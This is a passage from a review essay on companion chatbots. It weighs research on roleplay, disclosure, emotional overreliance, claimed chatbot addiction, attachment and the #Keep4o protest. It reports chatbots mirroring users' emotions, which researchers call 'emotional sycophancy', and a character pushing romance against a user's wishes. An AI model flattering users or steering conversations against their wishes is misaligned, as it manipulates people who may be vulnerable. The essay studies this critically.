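Kieserman and her co-authors conclude that people use the site mainly for intimate roleplay and for telling stories. The two often overlap, as with a mafia boss who falls in love with the user. An earlier study, *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), examined the opening greetings of 2.1 million characters and linked roughly one in four characters to an existing fictional world. This share is lower than either figure in the table, partly because the study's method avoided doubtful matches.

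In *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, NYU Tandon's summary of the research, Kieserman says the chatbots generally resemble fan fiction more than a replacement for companionship. The descriptions partly support her, since many set up a particular scene, such as a kidnapping or a class project, rather than an open-ended friendship. But creators write the descriptions before anyone starts talking, so they can't show what users then do with the characters. Some of the Reddit posts suggest that the story itself provides comfort. One user valued "being loved or taken care of by a significant other", which had never happened to them offline, and another felt healthier after bonding with characters who acted as parents.

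ChatGPT conversations also show that roleplay and companionship overlap. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, a language model classified 14.2% of exchanges as ones where users treated ChatGPT as a companion. Roleplay made up 43.3% of these exchanges, and mental health 24.3%. The model may have counted some users as seeking companionship when they only wanted an adventure story. Its relationship labels were right 72% of the time in a sample the researchers checked.

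The chatbot can also change the kind of conversation against the user's wishes. One Character.AI user complained on Reddit that a character proposed marriage immediately after a single compliment. Others were upset when family roleplay turned romantic. Kieserman and colleagues found that users complained far more often about the opposite problem, the site's filters cutting off scenes they wanted. Anyone reading these conversations would need to check who introduced the romance before treating it as evidence of what the user wanted.

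The study leaves out private characters, those in other languages and some popular imitations of real people. Its description of the site may also be out of date, since Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18.

### When the chatbot mirrors a feeling

To study conversations with companion chatbots, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected 107,033 images posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about these chatbots. Of these, 39,554 were screenshots of chats. The researchers then used a program that scores text for emotions to select 17,822 conversations in which the user strongly expressed at least one emotion. These excerpts averaged about six messages.

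The chatbots tended to mirror users' emotions. Frightened messages got frightened replies more often than chance would predict, and the same was true of all eight emotions in the study, including joy, anger and love. The overall association was modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose to 0.23 when the user's emotion was strong. Over a whole conversation, however, the chatbots expressed more love and optimism than users did, and less anger and disgust. When users were sad, the replies contained more optimism but less joy.

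Chu and his co-authors call this pattern "emotional sycophancy". They argue that it resembles the way people become close, when one person reveals something and the other responds with understanding. Their data are better evidence of mirroring than of closeness. Users and chatbots matched better in real conversations than when the team paired them at random from different conversations, but two strangers discussing the same film would probably also match better than random pairs. The study did not compare these conversations with human ones or measure whether anyone felt closer afterwards.

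Roleplay also makes the emotion results harder to interpret. It was one of the two main themes in the screenshots, along with romance and sex, and the emotion program could not distinguish a character's fear from the user's. Similarly, users wrote more words such as "I" and "my" in emotional messages, but this does not necessarily show self-disclosure, because users also write these words when speaking as a character.

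### How earlier disclosures affect later replies

A chatbot's reply can depend on what the user said many messages before. Social penetration theory, from psychology, holds that people grow closer by gradually telling each other more, and that this closeness leads them to share even more. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies the theory to chatbots and adds that users often tell chatbots sensitive things they would not share with other people. The effect of a past confession is hard to isolate in real chats because the topic, length and mood all change together.

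Kwok and colleagues got around this by having a language model play 42 users, each with a worry such as fear of abandonment and a topic such as work or family. These characters followed fixed patterns of disclosure. Some began with public facts and became steadily more vulnerable, some did the reverse, and others stayed at one depth. All of them ended with the same test messages, so any consistent difference in the replies had to come from the earlier conversation. The experiment shows how chatbots react to a history of disclosure, but it does not measure how quickly real people open up.

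Earlier disclosure made a detectable difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%) across four models and 26 measures of behavior. It most clearly affected whether the model accepted the user's own account of things. In one case, the user character made a shallow remark about concentrating on work and climbing. The model praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the conversation had deepened gradually, but called it a "shield" against what the user was really feeling when the conversation had been vulnerable throughout.

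The depth and duration of disclosures together seemed to matter more than a single very personal disclosure. When the researchers changed both depth and duration, 20.4% of comparisons differed, compared with no more than 2% when they changed only the deepest point. The design could not separate the effect of depth from that of duration, or from how recently the disclosure had occurred.

The effects also faded slowly. Of 38 differences present just after a vulnerable stretch, 30 were still detectable four shallow messages later, at a little over half their original size. One character had mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and coursework. When the character later needed to find the marking guide for a project, the model included advice on what to do if the search brought on another attack. Kwok and his co-authors did not test whether real users would find this thoughtful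 or wish the chatbot would drop the subject.

One study compared eight models with human volunteers from a collection of emotional support chats. When people were opening up, only three models differed clearly from the volunteers in how their acceptance of the user's account changed over the conversation, but all eight differed when people were pulling back to safer subjects. The comparison is rough because the human and machine conversations had similar patterns of depth but different content.

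### Hard cases

The phrase "I'd die without you" is usually a joke or a declaration of love. If a user writes it after the chatbot has found a lost recipe, it expresses thanks. In a vampire romance, it may be a line of dialogue. It deserves more attention if the user has just learned that the app is closing, or has spent the week describing how little else there is to live for. Only the surrounding conversation can separate these meanings, and even then it may not be enough, because people sometimes joke about things they mean.

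Violence is common in role-play and is usually just part of the story. One popular character on Character.AI begins with soldiers who have decided to torture the user for a confession, so the user knows what kind of scene to expect. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, an automated filter flagged sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm language in 26.8% of conversations, but that figure doesn't distinguish real threats from fictional violence such as a sword fight.

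Roleplay may also be self-disclosure when the user drops the character's voice, brings in real names and dates, or gives the character a problem that closely resembles their own. One Character.AI user on Reddit deliberately roleplayed situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, and described this as an important part of recovery. *When Chatbots Accommodate* excluded chats in which the user spoke as a narrator or a fictional character, so it provides little evidence about people who express real distress through a character. That exclusion and another for very short chats cut the sample from 553 donated transcripts to 145.

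A practical question can hide a crisis. Someone might ask, "If I leave my dog to a friend in my will, does she have to take him?" Nearly everyone who asks this is sensibly planning ahead, but a person planning suicide might use the same words. The same researchers had a second language model recheck the messages labelled as not vulnerable, and it found possible missed signs of vulnerability in 0.72% of them, or about 114 messages. The recheck could only find signs that were in the text, so it could not identify a suicidal person who asked about the dog and said nothing else.

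People who hide that they are in danger are also likely to be missing from the research. The screenshots come from people who wanted to show a conversation to strangers, and the donated chats come from people willing to share them. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* were paid adult volunteers from the United States and four European countries, each with at least 100 conversations. Only four were 65 or older. None of these samples is a good guide to how frightened teenagers or isolated pensioners talk to a chatbot.

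Affection can also hide distress. "Goodnight, my love. You're the only good part of my day" is warm, so a reader looking for signs of danger might pass over it, but it also implies that the rest of the day was bad. The user may be exaggerating out of love, or this may be as close as they come to admitting that they are miserable. The five categories in *When Chatbots Accommodate* don't include affection, so a coder would have to choose between distress and no vulnerability. If the user writes something similar every night and mentions fewer and fewer other people, it becomes more likely that they are miserable.

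## Emotional reliance and overreliance

It helps to have separate terms for turning to a chatbot for support, doing so in a damaging way, and any harm that results. Of two people who turn to a chatbot for comfort every night, one might have plenty of other company while the other has stopped answering calls from friends. Both rely on the chatbot, but only the second gives obvious cause for concern.

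Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose three such terms in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. Emotional reliance is the extent to which a person turns to a chatbot for emotional support and help managing feelings. It is not harmful in itself. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. For example, a person might be unable to stop using the chatbot, put it ahead of people, or let it make important personal decisions. Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the chatbot.

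People can rely too much on a chatbot without being harmed, because overreliance refers to how they use it, not to what happens to them. For example, a man might let a chatbot decide whether he should propose to his girlfriend and be happily married a year later. Harm can also occur without overreliance. A woman who opens a companion app only once a month might still be badly hurt when it insults her.

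Overreliance also differs from frequent use, affection and vulnerability. Someone who talks to Replika for an hour every evening, but readily stops when a friend calls, uses it often and may not overrely on it. Another user may call her chatbot "love" and still take her problems to her sister. A recently widowed man is vulnerable because of his situation, but he may not turn to a chatbot at all. All three may make overreliance more likely, but they are not evidence of it.

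### Why the amount of support is a poor test

Overreliance has a clear test when the questions are factual. A user who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer has relied on it too much. Someone who accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones relies on it appropriately, even if they ask a hundred questions a day. Researchers can measure factual overreliance by planting errors and counting how many people accept them.

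Comfort can't be checked against a correct answer. If a chatbot tells a grieving user "I'm here for you", the user makes no mistake by feeling better. Setting a limit on the amount of comfort would require deciding how much is too much. An hour a day might be a lot for a person with a busy family and very little for someone who is housebound.

Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance by its qualities, such as whether the person can stop or still makes their own decisions. This is more sensible than counting hours but requires more judgment. Whether reliance is exclusive depends partly on the rest of the person's life, which a chat may not reveal. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern "overreliance" can introduce unstated assumptions about how people ought to seek support or share intimacy. They are particularly concerned about people who have few other places to find company.

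### How the study counted overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues studied what overreliance looks like in real conversations, using chats donated to an earlier study, *How AI Companionship Develops*. That study surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. Nguyen and colleagues left out 37 who had sent only screenshots, then removed 41 transcripts that were entirely roleplay, because a character's words may not express the user's own feelings. This left 114 transcripts from 110 English-speaking adults aged 18 to 76.

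The team identified 14 behaviors from 44 earlier papers on reliance and attachment, and 35 harms from 69 papers on damaging relationships, both between people and between people and AI. Five of the paper's authors then coded the transcripts message by message, with three to five of them working independently on each transcript. A single message could receive several codes. The coders then reviewed their disagreements and kept a code only if most of them supported it.

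To count something as a harm, the coders also had to find a link to the chatbot. One man told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. The coders counted his distress at this response as relational harm, but not his pain at the affair, which came from his marriage.

The coders agreed fairly well. Their median agreement before discussion was 0.73 for the overreliance behaviors and 0.78 for the harms, where 1 is perfect. Only two codes fell below 0.60: distress after a conflict with the chatbot (0.58) and compulsive return to it (0.53). The team could not calculate agreement for 13 of the harms because they didn't appear in the final data. These figures show that people who know the scheme well can apply it consistently, but not that the behaviors amount to overreliance.

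At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user messages (9.8%). Half of the 72 transcripts had four or fewer such messages, while five had between 51 and 294 each and together accounted for 60.7% of the 1,243. Similarly, in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, a small number of people produced much of the emotional talk.

The table lists all 14 behaviors. The total of 1,711 instances is higher than the number of coded messages because some messages received more than one code.

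| Behavior | What the coders counted | Instances | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Telling the chatbot personally meaningful things, such as family trouble or money worries | 608 | 35 |
| Genuine companion | Treating it as a friend or partner, showing it affection, or attributing feelings or experiences to it | 457 | 58 |
| Parasocial trust | Treating its personal advice or opinions as credible | 201 | 22 |
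| Emotional dependence | Relying on it for comfort, relief or closeness | 178 | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Letting it judge one's feelings or make weighty personal decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Role distress | Getting upset when it departs from its expected character or role | 42 | 8 |
| Emotional contagion | Showing feelings that its words or tone have visibly changed | 32 | 9 |
| Attachment distress | Fearing or grieving its loss, or a change in it | 27 | 2 |
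| Identity integration | Describing it as part of who one is | 26 | 3 |
| Distress after conflict | Feeling hurt, rejected or betrayed by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity | Calling it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable compared with people | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Using it to fill a gap in human company | 7 | 4 |
| No need for others | Saying that it reduces the wish for human company | 5 | 5 |
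| Compulsive return | Going back to it despite trying to stop or knowing that it causes problems | 1 | 1 |

### Overreliance or ordinary companionship?

The two most common behaviors, sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all instances. People who talk to a chatbot for company will usually do both, since both are close to what companionship use means. They would do the same with a new friend, and few people would call that overreliance.

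The "genuine companion" code is especially broad. Nguyen and colleagues excluded casual politeness and clearly bounded roleplay, but one of their examples of the code is a user who asked a chatbot to share a story about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen. The request could reflect a deep bond, or the user may just have wanted a spy story. The code appeared in 58 of the 72 transcripts, so it strongly affects the headline figure of 63.2%.

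The paper defines even "emotional dependence" more broadly than the term suggests. The definition includes relying on the chatbot for comfort and acknowledging that it brought relief, which is very close to the paper's definition of ordinary reliance. A user who writes "Thanks, I feel better now" might qualify as emotionally dependent.

A stricter count would include only behaviors that clearly match the definition of overreliance. Compulsive return fits "compulsive", exclusivity and having no need for others fit "exclusive", and emotional deference fits "damaging to autonomy". These four behaviors account for 109 of the 1,711 instances, or 6.4%. At least 13 transcripts contain one or more of them, because 13 contain emotional deference, and at most 24 do, if no transcript contains more than one. That is 11% to 21% of the 114 transcripts, much less than 63.2%. Other researchers might choose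 a slightly different set, perhaps adding fear of losing the chatbot, but that behavior appeared in only two transcripts.

Nguyen and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They stress that disclosure, trust and companionship are not harmful in themselves, and they call the behaviors "overreliance-related" rather than proof of overreliance. They write that treating a chatbot as a genuine companion may be weak evidence of growing risk when it occurs alone, partly because it closely resembles ordinary social language. They see overreliance as a pattern of several behaviors, and they consider companionship more informative when it recurs alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress.

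This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what the headline figure means. If a single behavior is weak evidence of overreliance, then counting transcripts with at least one behavior is a poor way to measure how common overreliance is. The figure is better understood as the share of these chats in which the user showed some emotional involvement with the chatbot. To measure overreliance as the team describes it, researchers would need to specify which combinations of behaviors matter, count them, and test whether they lead to worse outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend following users over time to do this.

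The transcripts may also miss serious overreliance. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, half had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. Few people would try to give up a chatbot, fail and mention it in that time, which may be why compulsive return appeared only once. A user who has stopped seeing friends may also never tell the chatbot.

### Harm in twelve conversations

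Relational harm appeared in 12 of the 114 transcripts (10.5%), each from a different person. The coders found 117 instances. The most common code was general negative emotions (37), followed by dependency (19), anger (14), distress (9) and sadness (7). Only one instance concerned the user's wider social life, a divorce that the coders thought the chatbot had contributed to. The coders initially agreed in only a third of their decisions about the code for this kind of harm.

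The twelve cases vary greatly in seriousness. In the mildest, a user had a short, awkward chat with a character called Sarah, whose humour did not suit them, and turned down its offer of friendship. In another, a user told a chatbot called Hush that they had not noticed their loneliness until they started talking to it. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as harm because the conversation made the user more aware of being lonely. But this awareness might also have been useful, if the user then did something about it.

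In a more troubling case, a woman treated a chatbot called Alaric as her romantic partner. She felt guilty for not spending more time with it and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back. But she also credited it with helping to keep her alive. The study's coding scheme covers her guilt but has no codes for benefits, so it can't show whether the relationship did her more good than harm.

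In some cases the link between the harm and the chatbot is weak. After her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, one woman wrote that she was beginning to hate herself and could not afford one. The suggestion may have made her more aware of these feelings, but the chatbot did not cause her lack of money, and its advice was sensible.

Nguyen and colleagues counted how often each of the five most common behaviors occurred together with a harm. The counts are similar, ranging from 20 to 27, but some of the behaviors are more common than others, so the number of pairings per instance differs between them.

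| Behavior | Instances | Pairings with a harm | Pairings per 100 instances | Per 100, leaving out the "dependency" harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| Genuine companion | 457 | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| Parasocial trust | 201 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Emotional dependence | 178 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| Emotional deference | 87 | 20 | 23 | 16 |

The last column leaves out the dependency harm because the scheme counts "emotional dependence" as a behavior and "dependency" as a harm, so the two will tend to occur together by definition. Without that harm, most of the differences shrink, but emotional deference was still three to five times as likely to be paired with a harm as either of the two most common behaviors.

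One example is a woman who asked a chatbot called Gackt how to handle trouble with her boyfriend and told it that if they broke up and everything went badly, "I'll hold you responsible." (The paper lightly paraphrases users' messages to protect their privacy.) Deference is one of the behaviors that best fit the definition of overreliance, so this result gives some support to the idea that overreliance is riskier than companionship. The support is weak because all the harms come from twelve people. People already in trouble may also be more likely to ask a chatbot what to do, in which case the trouble would come before the deference.

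### Overreliance as an addiction

Other researchers describe the same problem as a behavioral addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity such as gambling rather than to a substance. Many of them use a list of six signs from the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: they need more and more of it for the same effect.
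- Withdrawal: they feel bad when they can't do it.
- Conflict: it interferes with work, relationships or other parts of life.
- Relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

Addiction and overreliance overlap, but they can occur separately. A woman who opens ChatGPT twice a month and lets it decide whether to leave her husband may be overrelying on it, but she is not addicted. A student who stays up until four every night writing vampire stories with a chatbot, and keeps failing to stop, may be addicted without wanting comfort from it. Addiction concerns whether people can control their use, while overreliance also includes how much authority they give the chatbot and whether it replaces other people.

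No major diagnostic manual recognises an addiction to chatbots. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the American Psychiatric Association's manual recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study. The World Health Organization's manual includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Its diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control over gaming, gaming that takes priority over other activities, and continued gaming despite bad consequences, typically over 12 months.

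Researchers do not agree on what they are measuring either. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Some studies were about compulsive use, some about letting AI do one's thinking, and some about emotional bonds. Almost all were surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time, and more than half recruited university students.

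The strongest critics reject the idea of chatbot addiction, at least for now. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) point out that questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction" adapt criteria for drug and alcohol problems, and that new technologies have often set off moral panics. They argue that researchers need convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning in daily life before calling heavy chatbot use an addiction, and they found no such evidence in existing research. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about social media questionnaires, which also borrow criteria from substance use and combine all the answers into one score.

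### What self-described addicts report

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) respond to the critics with first-hand accounts. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about chatbot addiction and analysed 334 in which people described their own. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms, most commonly salience (55%), followed by conflict (32%), relapse (23%), withdrawal (19%) and mood modification (14%). Tolerance was not among the symptoms they coded.

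Some of the accounts suggest more than enthusiasm. One person repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. Another neglected schoolwork to spend entire days on characters and stories. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found similar problems in teenagers' posts about Character.AI. Conflict was the most frequent sign of addiction in those posts, and 40 of them (12.6%) described putting the app ahead of everything else, including responsibilities and self-care.

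These accounts partly answer the critics' objection by showing that some people lose control of their chatbot use and suffer for it. They can't show how many, because the researchers sought out people who said they were addicted, and nobody examined those people to check. Even if every account is true, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues could still be right that most intensive use is harmless.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the accounts by what people were hooked on. The largest group, 125 cases, was immersed in roleplay and fictional worlds. Another 86 were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 could not stop asking it questions. The remaining accounts had too little information to classify. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts because they were pure roleplay. They had good reason to, but their study therefore leaves out what may be the most common form of compulsive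 chatbot use.

The groups also seemed to recover in different ways, although the numbers are tiny. All four people with a companion-type problem who tried spending more time with other people found it helpful, but none of the three roleplayers who tried it did. Roleplayers did better with substitutes such as writing, drawing or fan communities. If this pattern holds in larger studies, loneliness may be central to companion-type compulsive use but matter little in compulsive roleplay.

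### Companion roles and signs of addiction

*Frictionless Love* examines whether signs of addiction vary with the role a chatbot plays. A language model extracted 8,207 interactions with companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. It then assigned each companion one of ten roles and checked the user's writing for Griffiths' six signs.

Mood modification was the most common sign across the roles, with a share of 38% for chatbots in the role of romantic partner. Salience was most prominent for soulmates (32%) and romantic partners (29%). Conflict, which the study calls "life disruption", had a share of 25% for coaches, 19% for guardians and 17% for friends. The study therefore links trouble in daily life more to the practical roles than to the romantic ones.

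That finding would be important if the signs were reliable, but the study applies them loosely in its main example. A user wrote that she had sent her companion a picture of a burrito and was now "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The study counts this as two signs of addiction, mood modification and salience, and also as a harm, because the chatbot distracted her. Most people would call this a crush, and one distracted afternoon doesn't show whether she could stop using the chatbot.

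Another problem is that the study replaces the sign "tolerance" with "attachment to chatbot", which one part of the paper describes as use that escalates over time and another simply as dependency. The 15% share for romantic partners may therefore include people who are fond of their chatbot but use it no more than they did a year ago.

The language model also made mistakes, labelling the signs correctly 80% of the time in the 40 interactions that human annotators checked. For the largest community, r/CharacterAI, the study kept only posts with a vote score above 25, which probably favours funny or dramatic stories. The result for coaches also has a simpler explanation. People often want a coach because their work or relationships are already going badly, and they will mention those problems when they write about it.

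*Frictionless Love* found that mood modification, or using a chatbot to feel better, was the most common of the five signs of addiction from Griffiths' list among companion users in general. It was the least common in the accounts that Shen and colleagues collected by people who called themselves addicted. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that mood modification does not distinguish addiction from ordinary use, since people also call friends to cheer themselves up.

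Some of the other signs have the same weakness. People newly in love often think about the other person constantly and feel bad when they are apart. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated their relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. We would expect this if the questions partly measured how much people valued the relationship. Conflict and failed attempts to stop are better evidence of a problem, because a happy relationship does not normally involve either.

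### Early signs of problematic use

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to learn what comes before a problem, because posts and chat logs can't show this. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) did so in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They define problematic use as use that people struggle to control, as in addiction, and that gets in the way of the rest of their lives.

The participants had taken part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. Some had used AI as they normally would, while others had talked to an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters, such as stress or personal struggles. At the end, everyone answered questions about four possible motivations for using AI: getting things done or learning, entertainment, social contact, and escaping from problems. A year later, 114 of the 149 completed a questionnaire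 about problematic use.

Few of them had a problem. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint. Almost a quarter disagreed with every statement. This contrasts with the 63.2% that Nguyen and colleagues reported, but the two groups were very different. One group used companion apps, and the other was a general sample that mostly used AI for practical purposes.

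People with stronger motivation of any kind in 2024 tended to score higher in 2025. Those who reported any wish for social contact or escape later scored about half a point higher than those who reported none. The effect appeared largest for social motivation and smallest for getting things done, but the sample was too small to tell whether the four motivations differed. Of the personal characteristics, which included loneliness, impulsivity and existing mental health conditions, only age clearly predicted the score. Older participants scored higher, whereas Dagnino and colleagues found that studies of addictive use tended to identify younger people as more at risk.

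Suh and colleagues then examined what might explain the link between people's earlier motivation for using AI and their later problematic use score. They compared how often people used AI with whether they used it for emotional purposes, meaning "to manage my feelings" or "to overcome certain difficulties". Emotional use correlated more strongly with problematic use (0.69) than frequency did (0.44). In their statistical model, emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motivation and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%. Emotional use also accounted for most of the link for people who had wanted to get things done. Suh and colleagues conclude that risk lies in a "drift" towards emotional use, and that companies should pay attention to why people use AI as well as how much.

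This fits the idea that the amount of use is a poor guide, but evidence for a drift is missing. Suh and colleagues asked about emotional use only once, at the same time as problematic use, and they acknowledge that this can't show whether anyone's use changed or whether emotional or problematic use came first. The study also has no earlier measure of problematic use, and some people may already have had a problem in 2024.

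The questions also overlap. The team adapted its measure of problematic use from a questionnaire that asks about turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is hard to distinguish from using it to manage feelings. Some of the correlation of 0.69 may therefore come from asking nearly the same thing twice. The team also dropped two of the original questions, one about feeling anxious or irritable without access and one about failed attempts to cut down, because they resembled items elsewhere in the survey. These two questions correspond to withdrawal and relapse, so the score leaves out some of the most direct evidence of lost control.

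The assigned conversations provide a better test of cause and effect. A year after the experiment, people assigned to discuss their feelings with a chatbot every day for five weeks showed no detectable difference in problematic use from those who had carried on as normal. But being assigned to confide in a chatbot is different from regularly choosing to, and the study could easily have missed a small effect. The 35 people who did not return for the follow-up were also more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who stayed), so the study probably lost some of the participants most at risk.

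## Attachment, and what losing a chatbot shows about it

People often say they are attached to a chatbot, but psychologists use the word more narrowly. In the theory that the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed from work on young children and their parents, attachment is a lasting bond with a particular figure and has four features. The table gives an example of each, along with something comparable that an adult might do with a chatbot.

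| Mark | A child with a parent | An adult with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Follows the parent from room to room | Goes to some trouble to reach this particular chatbot |
| Safe haven | Runs to the parent after a fall | Turns to it when frightened or upset |
| Secure base | Explores the playground because the parent is on the bench | Attempts something difficult because the chatbot will be there afterwards |
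| Distress at separation | Cries when the parent leaves | Suffers when it disappears or changes |

A person can be attached to a chatbot that does not return the affection, because attachment describes the person who seeks comfort. Babies, for example, become attached to their parents without looking after them.

A chatbot can easily serve as a safe haven, because it answers at any hour. Seeking closeness is harder to judge. A child has to cross the room to reach a parent, but opening ChatGPT takes almost no effort, so people who open it often may only be acting out of habit. To show that a chatbot is a secure base, researchers would need evidence that it helps people do more away from it, such as applying for a daunting job. Distress at separation is rarely visible because most users never have to do without their chatbot, so the best available test is how they react when a company withdraws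 or alters it.

### The case against calling it attachment

In a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors examined 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). They concluded that these bonds can matter to people, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

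Their main reason is that researchers use the word "attachment" for very different experiences. Someone may see human qualities in a chatbot, enjoy its company or feel a one-sided tie to it, as people do to television presenters, without using it as a secure base or becoming distressed when it is unavailable. The review is equally strict about what counts as addiction, and it objects to grouping animal-like care robots and scripted chatbots with programs that can discuss any topic.

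For example, one of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is part of having a safe haven, but it doesn't show whether the students missed Replika when they couldn't use it.

Some newer questionnaires have a similar gap. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item "AI Attachment Scale" that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. The scale measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral consideration for the AI. Emotional closeness includes comfort, which resembles a safe haven, but no part of the scale specifically covers a secure base or separation.

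Studies of "attachment anxiety", a tendency to worry about rejection by other people, can add to the confusion. Dolan cites a study in which people with more of this anxiety reported more problematic chatbot use. The result helps identify who has problems with chatbots, but it does not establish that their bond with the chatbot is an attachment.

The review has weaknesses too. The team no longer had the records of its original database search, so it had to check and rebuild its list of studies, and it does not claim the list is complete. Its conclusion is also about a lack of evidence, and researchers who never asked about separation could not have found distress at it, even if participants would have felt it.

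### The case for calling it attachment

Other researchers think attachment theory applies to relationships with chatbots. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents it as a way to explain how chatbots create deep emotional bonds. *Human-AI attachment* lists qualities that could make a chatbot a good safe haven, including responding to people's needs without criticism and carrying none of the social risks of a human relationship.

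*What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a new category instead, defined as a sustained, emotionally invested bond with a digital entity that responds or seems to respond. Many companion users would fit this definition, but partly because it is looser, with no mention of a secure base or distress at separation.

A better reply to the review is that some people treat one particular chatbot as irreplaceable and mourn when they lose it, which habit and pleasant company do not easily explain. People who grieve even when another chatbot is available show one of the signs of attachment that the review found lacking.

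### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and a student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. It later scheduled GPT-4o's final shutdown for 13 February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*.

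Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and labelled it with whichever of ten codes applied. About 27% of posts showed relational attachment, describing GPT-4o as a unique character, a source of comfort or a lost friend. About 13% showed instrumental dependency, such as having built a workflow around the model, and 6% showed both. Most posts (59%) received none of the codes.

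Some of the posts closely match the psychologists' marks of attachment. One user called GPT-4o "my safe haven". Another, whose chatbot was named Hugh, wished for "a chance to say goodbye". A third wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." All three could still have talked to GPT-5 in the same app, so they were missing more than access to a chatbot.

The 27% is a share of protest posts, so it doesn't measure how many GPT-4o users felt attached. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Lai also notes that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. The figure includes posts that praise the model's character without expressing distress.

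*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting #Keep4o as grief driven by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Lai's results suggest it was both. One creative professional described GPT-4o as a business partner and said that losing it without notice hurt the business. Someone who has spent months learning to get good work out of a model has a practical reason to object when it disappears, whether or not they were attached to it.

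### Was the loss of choice what drove the protest?

Lai argues that neither attachment nor dependency fully explains why individual complaints became a collective protest. She attributes the shift to OpenAI taking away the choice of model. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

To test this, she used lists of phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice. She then checked whether the post also demanded rights, such as a say in OpenAI's decisions, or used the language of grief, friendship and betrayal.

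| How the post describes the loss of choice | Posts | Demands rights | Expresses grief, friendship or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that described coercion were more than three times as likely as other posts to demand rights, but no more likely to express grief. This suggests that anger at OpenAI and grief for GPT-4o were partly separate, so a count of angry posts would be a poor measure of distress at separation.

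The evidence that the loss of choice caused the protest is much weaker. The high figure comes from 31 posts, 16 of which demanded rights. Posts that mentioned the loss explicitly but in milder words were no more likely to demand rights than the rest. Lai calls the result "suggestive" and describes the links as associations, although her summary calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst". Objecting to the loss of choice also overlaps with demanding rights, because someone who says a company forced a change on them is already close to saying that it should have asked.

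A more basic problem is that every post in the sample carried the protest hashtag. To find out what turns a private complaint into a public protest, Lai would also have needed to study people who were unhappy about GPT-5 but did not join the protest.

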